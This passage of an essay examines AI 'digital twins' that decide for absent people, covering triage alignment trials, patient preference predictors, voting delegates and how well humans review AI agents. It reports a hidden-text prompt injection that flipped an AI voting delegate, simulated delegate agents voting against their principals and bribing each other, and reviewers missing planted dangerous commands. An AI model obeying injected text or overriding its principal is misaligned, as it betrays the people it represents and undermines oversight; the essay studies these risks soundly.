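- **C** is how far her judgement tracks the part of the outcome that the weighted sum misses, perhaps because she spots a pattern in the cues or knows something the model's builder didn't record.

All four are correlations, and they combine like this:

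her accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The model of her applies her weights with perfect consistency but has none of her extra knowledge, so its accuracy is simply:

model's accuracy = G × Re

Because Rs is below 1 for any real person, the model avoids the errors caused by her inconsistency, but it also loses the accuracy that her extra knowledge added.

In their working paper *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected these figures for 259 judgement tasks, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements. The averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the calculated accuracy of their models averaged 0.64. With the other averages held fixed, C would have to rise to about 0.35 for the judge to be as accurate as her model.

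The advantage over experts is less certain. Kaufmann and Wittmann looked only at tasks resembling real decisions and left out studies that gave judges feedback. Across 52 tasks, using the model raised the correlation by an average of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but 0.03 for experts, which is statistically compatible with no gain. Correcting a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall gain to 0.23. The model did at least as well as the judge in about four fifths of the tasks. Judges did clearly better in some of the others, such as when clinicians estimated patients' IQs from inkblot test results.

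This evidence weakens the argument that a manager's twin is wrong whenever it disagrees with the manager, because a model can depart from a person's judgement and do better as a result. But that holds only where a later outcome shows who was right, such as whether a supplier delivers on time. No later event settles whether a junior engineer deserved to go to a conference.

### Rare cues

Bootstrapping fails when the judge notices something important that the model cannot account for. Suppose an invoice arrives from a familiar supplier with new bank details, and the manager stops the payment because she suspects fraud. A model built without data on bank details ignores the change. If the data include bank details but they changed in only two of 1,000 past invoices, the model has too few examples to learn how much a change matters.

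A model can fail in this way even when its average accuracy is very good. Suppose the manager handles 10,000 invoices, of which 20 are fraudulent. She gets 5 per cent of the genuine ones wrong through ordinary inconsistency, at a cost of $30 each, and misses five of the frauds, at a cost of $5,000 each. The model gets only 2 per cent of the genuine ones wrong but misses all 20 frauds.

| | Manager | Model |
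|---|---|---|
| Invoices decided correctly | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| Cost of errors on genuine invoices | $14,970 | $5,990 |
| Cost of missed frauds | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $39,970 | $105,990 |

The model makes fewer than half as many errors and costs more than two and a half times as much.

The published studies don't test rare cues directly, but some of their results suggest the same conclusion. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave the judges a fixed list of cues and 0.13 when the judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, which is closer to how people work in a real office. Karelaia and Hogarth think the judges in the second group were using information the researchers had left out. The model's advantage was smaller in the tasks without a fixed list, and for judges with more expertise.

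Unlike Goldberg's weighted sums, a twin built on a language model can use a sentence about new bank details that nobody thought to turn into a number. Its general training may also have covered the fact that fraudsters send such messages. But its prediction of how this manager would respond is still a guess if something appears in her record once or not at all. A company can avoid the guess by writing a rule that sends her every invoice with changed bank details, but somebody has to think of each such rule in advance.

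### Separating noise from real change

If the manager refuses a request because she has decided that one-day conferences are a waste of money, her twin should start refusing them too, but it should arguably ignore a refusal she made because she slept badly. Nobody can tell from a single refusal which reason she had.

Repeating questions at different intervals can help separate noise from real change. Noise appears even after a day and shouldn't grow with time, whereas real change accumulates. If a decision-maker repeats 80 per cent of her rulings after a day and 74 per cent after a year, noise probably accounts for the first 20 points of disagreement and change for the other six.

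Keswani and colleagues found signs of such accumulation within two weeks. Models fitted to separate sessions from the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12. The researchers also trained models on single sessions from the 153 least steady participants. For three of the four sessions used for training, the models made more errors as more time passed since that session.

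Even a steady trend in people's choices can have more than one cause. Another 196 participants, who answered the repeated pairs more consistently, came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. If they grew tired and started taking shortcuts, a twin should copy their early answers, but if they worked out what they cared about by making choices, it should copy the late ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time even if their preferences haven't changed.

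None of these studies followed anyone for years, so they don't show how quickly a manager's twin would become outdated. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods but didn't measure them. The fingerprint study lasted seven months, but it tested a trained skill, and skills may well be more stable than values.

Suppose a twin matches 85 per cent of the manager's rulings when it is new and is never updated. Each year, she reverses her usual answer on some share of the kinds of request she handles.

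| Kinds of request she reverses each year | Time until the match falls from 85% to 80% |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 7 years |
| 5% | about 17 months |
| 20% | about 4 months |

A twin could last most of a decade or less than half a year, and a company can't tell which without measuring its own manager's consistency. Reliably detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent by comparing two separate batches of repeated requests would take roughly 1,000 rulings in each batch. At 40 requests a week, each batch would take her about six months. Asking her what she has changed her mind about would be quicker, but she may not have noticed the changes.

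### Copying, averaging or correcting

A company that builds a twin of an inconsistent person has to decide whether to reproduce the inconsistency. For the request that the manager approves 80 per cent of the time, it could build a twin that also refuses one time in five. Two engineers who submitted identical requests might then get different answers, and no one could tell them why.

The twin could instead average her behaviour, as Goldberg's models did, and always give her usual answer. It would treat the engineers equally, and her bad days would no longer affect the company. But it would turn any tendency into a fixed rule, whether she followed it 80 per cent of the time or 51 per cent. If her occasional refusals kept her within budget, the twin would overspend.

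Correcting her means building the reflective twin, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which decisions are mistakes. If she regrets her refusals, the corrected twin should approve every time. But if she refuses on days when she has checked the accounts and seen that the team can't afford the trip, the refusals are her best decisions, and the corrected twin should perhaps refuse every time.

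Averaging seems right for taxi receipts, where she probably wouldn't stand by most of the variation in her answers and little depends on any one case. Where outcomes are recorded, as with late deliveries, the company can do better by fitting a model to them, as the last row of Goldberg's results shows. That model is no longer a twin of her, though. For decisions that depend on her values, somebody has to ask her which of her answers she stands by, and ask again when her answers change.

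The company should choose between an averaging twin and a corrected one before it tests anything, because the usual score favours averaging. Suppose she approves a request 80 per cent of the time but might, on reflection, want to refuse it every time. A corrected twin that always refused it would match only 20 per cent of her rulings on that request.

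## Twins tried on triage, medical treatment and voting

Battlefield triage, the care of patients who can't speak for themselves, and voting all involve higher stakes than the surveys researchers usually use to test twins. However, most tests in these settings still use simulated casualties, imagined illnesses or non-binding votes. The biggest difference between the settings is that a medic or voter could usually decide without a twin, while an unconscious patient can't.

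### Copying a medic's priorities

In the Moment, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, builds AI systems for decisions that have no agreed right answer. Its first phase dealt with triage, in which a medic with too many casualties chooses whom to treat first. Turek (2024) explains in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the systems should share the decision-making attributes of trusted people, such as how much risk they accept or how closely they follow rules.

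McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe tests with four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Merit focus is how much a medic considers patients' moral responsibility for what happened. Affiliation focus is how much she favours patients close to her own unit. Personal safety is how much she protects herself under threat, and "search or stay" is how much she looks for more casualties instead of treating the ones she has.

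The medic works through a set of scenarios, and her choices give her a score on each attribute. A language model then rates how strongly each option in a new case expresses each attribute, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors. A simple calculation picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's scores.

Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on merit focus and 0.2 on affiliation focus. After a crash, two people need a tourniquet: a civilian passenger and a soldier from her own unit who caused the crash. The language model rates treating the civilian first at 0.9 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation, and treating the soldier first at 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation. The differences from her scores add up to 0.2 for treating the civilian first and 1.4 for treating the soldier first, so the system chooses to treat the civilian first.

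A twin like this is easy to inspect, because anyone can read the scores and see which ones the decision depended on. But it copies very little of the medic. If each attribute had ten levels, the four together could distinguish 10,000 kinds of medic, which takes about 13 bits. Even Branwen, who is optimistic about how simply a model can describe a person, allows for thousands of bits. Two medics with identical scores could disagree about whether to treat a child before an adult, or whether a quiet patient is bleeding internally.

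McVay and colleagues report that the scores helped predict the order in which medics treated patients, and whom they evacuated, in a less scripted virtual-reality exercise.

A language model given the medic's past decisions instead of four scores may not make good use of them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's own choices about which patient should receive a kidney, then tested them on that person's other choices. The examples brought little or no improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right about 82 per cent of the time when people had to pick a patient, and 76 per cent when they could also remain undecided. So where a fixed list of facts describes each case, a simple model of one person may work better than a language model with examples in its prompt.

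### Trusting a machine that shares your priorities

In the Moment measures alignment and trust rather than judging its systems by how many patients survive. Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. The programme gives each pairing of person and machine an alignment score, based on how similar their decisions are on the chosen attributes. It then tests whether people delegate more readily when the score is high.

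McVay and colleagues showed decisions by several AI systems to 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. One system followed a profile close to the participant's own, another followed a profile far from it, and a baseline system followed none. Participants trusted better-aligned systems more, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. Squaring those figures suggests that alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

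Participants who had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that they noticed the difference and cared about it. But both options were AI systems, so the figure doesn't measure how many medics would have preferred to decide for themselves or hand the patient to a colleague.

The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, also has a target of 85 per cent, up from 60. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes this as people's preference for aligned systems over baseline ones. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be much bolder. The first description is probably right, because it fits the experiment that McVay and colleagues ran.

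DARPA planned for the second phase of In the Moment to cover triage after mass-casualty events (*In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop*, 2023). Kitware now describes moving into cybersecurity and aiming for "human-off-the-loop delegation to AI in high-stakes domains", in which the system would decide without a person taking part. McVay and colleagues suggest a more modest medical use, as an emergency back-up.

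Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. These attributes included merit, affiliation, and how much weight participants gave to the length and quality of a patient's remaining life. Participants then reviewed the answers of a lead "medic" whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't, and decided whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

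Hiding the AI from participants separates the effect of shared priorities from their feelings about machines, but it also means the trials can't show whether they would knowingly entrust casualties to a machine. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

Even a strong link between alignment and delegation would show only that people hand decisions to machines that resemble them, not that the decisions are good. For example, a medic who unfairly favors her own unit would probably feel most comfortable with a system that does the same.

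The scenarios avoid this problem by having no right answers, which is reasonable when the choice is between a wounded attacker and his victim. But real triage also involves facts, such as which of the two will die within ten minutes. A medic who trusts a system because it shares her values may also trust it about the facts, which it can get wrong.

### How well relatives guess

When a patient can't speak, a surrogate, often the patient's spouse or child, has to decide about treatment. Under the usual standard, called substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, notes that most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and that very few patients can take part in that decision.

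*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how the 16 studies worked in Shalowitz and colleagues' review of how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in imagined situations, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, more than 90% of which involved treatment needed to save or sustain life.

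Surrogates were right about patients' wishes 68 per cent of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't significantly help either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

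Some individual studies offer more encouraging evidence that talking helps. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which lists this study among others, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent across the results it collects, with a range from 33 to 100 per cent.

These percentages can also make surrogates look better than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 patient-surrogate pairs on hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who would refuse it. Predicting that every patient would accept the drug would have been right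 97.5 per cent of the time.

Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Surrogates and patients each chose the drug 97.5 per cent of the time, so they would agree about 95.1 per cent of the time by chance. They actually agreed 96 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In another of the four scenarios, kappa was slightly below zero.

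### Predicting one patient's wishes

If relatives predict a patient's wishes little better than a guess based on the typical patient, a statistical model might do as well and spare them some of the strain. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces this idea to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with formally proposing a patient preference predictor in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their backgrounds, values, experiences and treatment preferences. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

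Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group, when a religious widow of 80, for example, may disagree with most others like her. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised version that would further train a language model on material by or about the patient. They call it a kind of "digital psychological twin".

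Some critics think such a twin would be unnecessary if the patient left clear evidence of what she wanted, because her family could read it, and unhelpful if she didn't, because the model would have little to learn from. But many people probably fall between these cases and have left scattered remarks about illness and dependence in years of messages that no relative would have time to read. A model could at least find those remarks and show them to the family.

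Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully check the twin's predictions. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and she can't be asked. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can never confirm that they were right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Her daughter's guess is equally hard to check, so Earp and colleagues propose comparing the methods on people who can still say what they want. Researchers could also study people who are close to losing capacity, comparing predictions from older data with what those people say shortly before losing it and, where possible, after they recover.

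The most substantial test so far used a statistical model rather than a language-model twin. Starke and Jox, two critics of the personalised predictor, helped to build it. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that the team used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a health and ageing survey to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographics, another information probably found in health records, and a third more about the person's own preferences.

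All three versions predicted better than the participants' partners, who would often have to decide for them, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. That is only slightly above the 68 per cent in Shalowitz and colleagues' review, and how impressive it is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, for example, predicting "yes" for everyone would be only about six points less accurate.

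Tests of language models are at an earlier stage. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* found that GPT-4 predicted choices between two cancer treatments with about 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer.

The National University of Singapore's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. If participants saw the prototype's suggestion before giving their own view, it may have caused some of that agreement. Earp and colleagues write that they haven't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

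None of these tests involved patients who had lost the capacity to decide, and people's wishes can shift even while they are describing them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an agent to make care decisions for them over five rounds of scenarios, and nine revised at least one stated preference. One cut the ratings for trade-offs involving pain and cost from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". Some participants changed their settings to steer the agent's reasoning, not just because their views had shifted, which makes the log of changes hard to interpret.

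Families seem willing to consult a patient preference predictor but not to be bound by its predictions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 people who had made treatment decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea, and the other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Participants generally thought surrogates should choose how treatment decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictions to refuse expensive care.

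A predictor could be quite useful as a second opinion. Suppose a daughter and a predictor are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated. Their answers will match in 58 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and matching answers will be right about 84 per cent of the time. When the answers differ, the daughter knows to think again. The benefit in practice would be smaller, because both would rely on what patients usually want and so make some of the same mistakes.

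The model may be better used before the patient falls ill. Earp and colleagues mention other researchers' suggestion that it could draft an advance directive, the document in which people record their wishes about future care. The patient could then correct the draft while she is still able to. Her family would be following instructions she had approved, and her corrections would show how accurately the model had predicted her wishes.

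### Delegates judged by the group's decision

A voter's delegate doesn't have to match everything the voter would have said, since only some of it affects the result. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, therefore judge a delegate by what happens to the group's decision when it takes a person's place. They argue that demanding a perfect copy is too strict, because differences in style may not matter. Comparing single replies can also be too lenient, because small differences may build up as a discussion goes on. In simplified form, their measure is:

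gap = difference between how good the outcome is for participants, on average, with the person and with the delegate

A good delegate keeps this gap small even under whichever decision procedure makes it largest.

Jarrett and colleagues used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a statement the group might accept. Each person then critiqued the statement, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models on the critiques of 1,828 participants and tested them on the other 462. These delegates wrote only the critiques and were given the person's own opinion, so the person had already done much of the task.

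In one discussion of a wealth tax, a participant supported some form of tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger trained delegate made the same point. The smaller one agreed with the draft and praised its nuance but left out the participant's objection.

Trained delegates caused little or no loss in participants' likely agreement with the final statement, even when they replaced the whole group, while untrained ones caused a significant loss. However, the study used another AI model to estimate this agreement instead of asking the participants. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest test and that this model is only a substitute for it.

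Replacing a single participant is also an easy test, because the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques. Voting tests have the same weakness. Suppose a delegate votes for one member of a 101-member committee, and the other 100 members are each equally likely to vote yes or no. Those 100 will split 50–50 only about 8 per cent of the time, so a delegate that always votes against its principal's wishes will leave the result unchanged in about 92 per cent of votes. Testing the delegate under several procedures would expose it, since it would fail at once under one where its vote alone decided the result.

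Jarrett and colleagues built their delegates for simulations, such as testing a voting procedure before real people use it. They say they aren't proposing delegates as substitutes for human accountability.

### Correcting a delegate afterwards

Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), goes further by letting agents join debates while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through open debates and joins those it judges it has enough information on. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements competing to become the group's position, and may propose one of its own. A voting method then picks the winner from all the rankings.

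The user can edit or withdraw an opinion at any time, or tell the agent to rewrite it, and the site immediately recalculates the result. Once a week, another language model looks for the action most likely to misrepresent the user, and the site emails the user a link to it. This resembles the sampling a manager might do after her leave, except that the model chooses the sample.

Only eight of the 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Other results suggest that the agents didn't represent their users especially well, although most users may have been satisfied. Opinions that agents wrote alone had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same debate, where 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of these. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents working alone began their opinions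 with the same words.

Giving agents a longer memory of their users didn't help, and the opinions of agents with more material were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. That would fit Peng and colleagues' finding that survey twins are too much alike.

Correcting the agent also doesn't change what it has already posted. If a user tells it that it has misunderstood her view of nuclear power, it updates its memory and does better in later debates. But she has to find and change each earlier post herself, so a more active agent leaves her more to correct. The site also has no way to distinguish revisions she makes because the agent was wrong from those she makes because she has changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking her.

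### Voting agents under pressure

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist, tested an AI voting delegate on himself. He started with company ballots because shareholders can already vote by proxy. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, published in his newsletter Free Systems, he describes writing out his views on corporate governance with Claude. He then deliberately chose a difficult proposal, which asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting against it, for the reasons he would have given.

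He then added text to the proposal that the model could read but a human reader couldn't see, and the delegate switched sides. He found a way to do this in about ten minutes. The delegate still had the same information about his views, so a good match on ordinary proposals doesn't protect against people who write proposals to fool it.

Hall also built an agent to imitate ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real proposals, but small changes in wording noticeably changed the agreement rate. ISS is easier to imitate than a person because it works from stated principles. If Hall adjusted the instructions while checking them against the same 35 proposals, the agent would probably do worse on new ones. Hall concludes that he won't let his own delegate vote unsupervised again any time soon.

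His students had less success in copying themselves. Hall and two colleagues report in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* that 30 students in a class voted yes or no on ten shareholder proposals, without knowing the purpose of the exercise. The students later explained their views to personal agents, which voted on the same proposals. The agents matched their students 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

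A coin toss is a weak baseline for judging the agents. If about two thirds of the class voted the same way on a typical proposal, a single program that always voted with the majority would have matched individual votes more often than the average personal agent did.

Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. If every agent had a 62 per cent chance of matching each vote, two or more perfect scores would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so some agents were probably better than others. One student had asked her agent for the questions she would find hardest, and the other had told his to argue with him. Either method may make an agent more accurate, or these two students may just have had more predictable views.

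Many of the students weren't sure what they thought about the proposals. Claude sometimes suggested a principle that felt right to them, but at other times they felt it was doing their thinking for them. The students had voted before they met their agents, so this influence couldn't have made the agents look more accurate, though it could have made them look less accurate if the conversations changed a student's mind.

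The following week, the agents met in a simulated legislature to vote on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy and sell votes. Students could watch the public debate and their own agent's reasoning, but they couldn't redirect the agent or veto its decisions. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Several agents bribed others that were already voting their way.

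One student was pleased that his agent sold its vote on the proposal he cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, which he thought a good legislator would do for him. If the agent had been scored only on matching his votes, it would have lost a point for this. An agent that bargains therefore needs information about how strongly its principal feels about each issue and what the principal would trade, which a list of yes-or-no answers doesn't provide. The same is true of a manager's twin that negotiates with suppliers instead of approving or rejecting requests.

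### Where a mistake comes to light

The three settings differ in what a good match would prove and in what the principal can do about a bad one.

| | Triage | Treatment | Voting and deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a match | Similar priorities on a few attributes | The choice the patient would have made | The same vote, or an equally acceptable group decision |
| How to check it | Give the medic and the system the same scenarios | Test people who can still answer; the actual decision can't be checked | Ask the voter |
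| When the principal can correct it | Before an emergency, but seldom during one | Only before losing capacity | Until the result takes effect, if she looks |

A twin is easiest to justify for the patient, because the alternative is another person's guess. If its predictions are slightly more accurate than her daughter's, it could improve her care even though it is often wrong. But it would get almost no feedback from the decisions that mattered, so nobody could tell whether it was getting worse. Deferring doubtful cases wouldn't work in the usual way either, because the twin could pass them only to a relative, whose guess may be no better.

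Voters can check and correct their delegates if they are willing to spend the time. The medic may be able to check the system's answers in training but be too busy, or too badly wounded, to intervene in a real emergency.

The spending manager is in much the same position as the voter. She can decide for herself when she returns, and the company can reverse some of the payments. Her twin therefore has to meet a higher standard than the patient's. A twin that is right 70 per cent of the time might be good enough to help a family decide for a patient, but a manager whose twin got three requests in ten wrong would do better to leave them until she returned.

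## What human reviewers catch and how much review is enough

Recent experiments with people who supervise AI agents suggest that reviewers miss a great deal. The manager can review her twin's decisions when she returns, but this protects the company only if she notices the bad ones. People who want permanent review usually assume that she would, as do people who want to reduce review gradually, because they rely on reviewers to establish that the twin is doing well.

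### Planted errors

The largest of these experiments involved Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automated check, which uses a separate model to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

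The human testers blocked only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was making the automated check the default for most of its paying customers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a manager reviewing her own budget. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for. Even a manager who caught three times as many dangerous decisions as these testers would miss about six in ten.

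Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Tiredness or habit may explain the drop, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83 per cent even early on.

Less obvious errors are hard to catch even when people look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't expose the problem, or saw evidence of the defect and misread it. Similarly, a manager might check that an invoice adds up but miss that the goods never arrived.

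A better display may not make reviewers much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With a detailed log of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that greatly affected the result. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so a company that only asked its reviewers how they liked the display would probably have judged it a success despite the lack of improvement in accuracy.

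### Approving without reading

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. A careful reviewer would do the same if that many commands were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. The planted commands are much better evidence of how carefully people review.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent is trying to do. But a user can reject a sound plan because she wants something else, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

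Many users also avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands run on the command line. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Experience changes how people supervise AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

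Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises how little interruptions increase. Both interpretations fit the figures, but neither shows whether experienced users catch more errors. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

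OpenAI has also replaced many human approvals with a second AI agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval under the old system. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, and the other three had to wait for a person. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewing agent refused 90.3 per cent of harmful actions by an overeager agent.

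These results are strong evidence that companies can use automated reviewers to check for certain dangers, such as deleting a database without permission, which is a mistake for almost any user. But refusing a junior engineer's conference request may be right for one manager and wrong for another, so an automated reviewer of a twin would need to know the manager's preferences. If it learned them from the same records as the twin, it might miss the same things.

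### Losing the skill to review

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As an automatic system does more of the work, its human operators get less practice and know less about what the system is doing. Yet they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite research linking long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills. Some of their evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure how well people catch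 bad decisions. This includes developers' accounts of their own boredom and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

Still, the loss of practice could be large. A manager who handles 40 requests a week makes about 2,080 decisions a year. If her twin takes over 98 per cent of them, she is left with about 42 a year, probably the hardest ones. A deputy who joins after the twin takes over may never learn to judge ordinary requests.

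Careless approvals can also make the twin worse. If it learns from the decisions she approves, one she approved without thinking counts the same as one she considered carefully. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on careless approvals could reward confident, easily skimmed explanations, because a tired reviewer will approve them.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies ask of them, and that these policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable because a person is nominally checking it. He would require a government agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using the system. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether anyone could do it at every decision. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the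 oversight duties in the EU's AI Act a poor fit for agents that are meant to run largely without people.

### Three explanations for a doubtful answer

A reviewer can check a calculation by working out the right answer, but checking a twin requires knowing what its principal thinks, and often only the principal knows that. Andersson and Elmqvist name three explanations that a colleague who doubts the twin can't tell apart: a schema gap (the twin's picture of the person is wrong), an epistemic gap (the colleague doesn't know the person's view) and a model artifact (the language model has malfunctioned).

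Suppose the manager's twin tells an engineer that the manager no longer thinks conferences in Berlin are worthwhile. The engineer can't tell from the message which of three things happened. The manager may have said this about one bad conference, and the twin may have applied the remark too widely. If so, the company should correct the twin's information. She may have changed her mind without telling the engineer, in which case the company should do nothing. Or the model may have made it up, and if it did, the company should look for a fault in the model.

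People normally learn when to distrust a machine by seeing it make mistakes. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that a twin's colleagues can't do this, because they have no independent way to learn the person's views. They call the boundary between a twin's good and bad answers "structurally unlearnable". This seems too strong for the manager's twin, because she comes back after two weeks and the engineer can ask her. It fits better when the person is permanently unavailable. Their argument also comes from designing a simulated workplace, not from an experiment.

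The twin could mark which statements the manager wrote and which it inferred, and link each inference to its source. If the engineer could open the email about Berlin, he would see that it concerned only one conference. A source wouldn't help, though, if the manager had changed her mind since writing it. Colleagues would also need an easy way to raise doubts with the manager herself, because some may not want to appear to be questioning their boss.

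### Whether the manager would notice

The manager has an advantage over the engineer because she can ask herself what she thinks. But on borderline requests, nearly any answer may look like one she could have given. If she would approve a request seven times in ten, her twin's refusal won't seem strange to her.

One such mismatch hardly matters, but a twin could refuse far more borderline requests than she would without making a single decision that looked wrong. If she would approve about 35 of 50 such requests and her twin approves 20, she might accept each refusal when she reads it on its own, but counting the approvals would reveal the difference.

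She may also adopt the twin's answer as her own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before making their own. A twin could be especially persuasive because it gives reasons that sound like hers. Existing trials offer only hints of this. For example, some Stanford students felt that Claude was doing their thinking for them.

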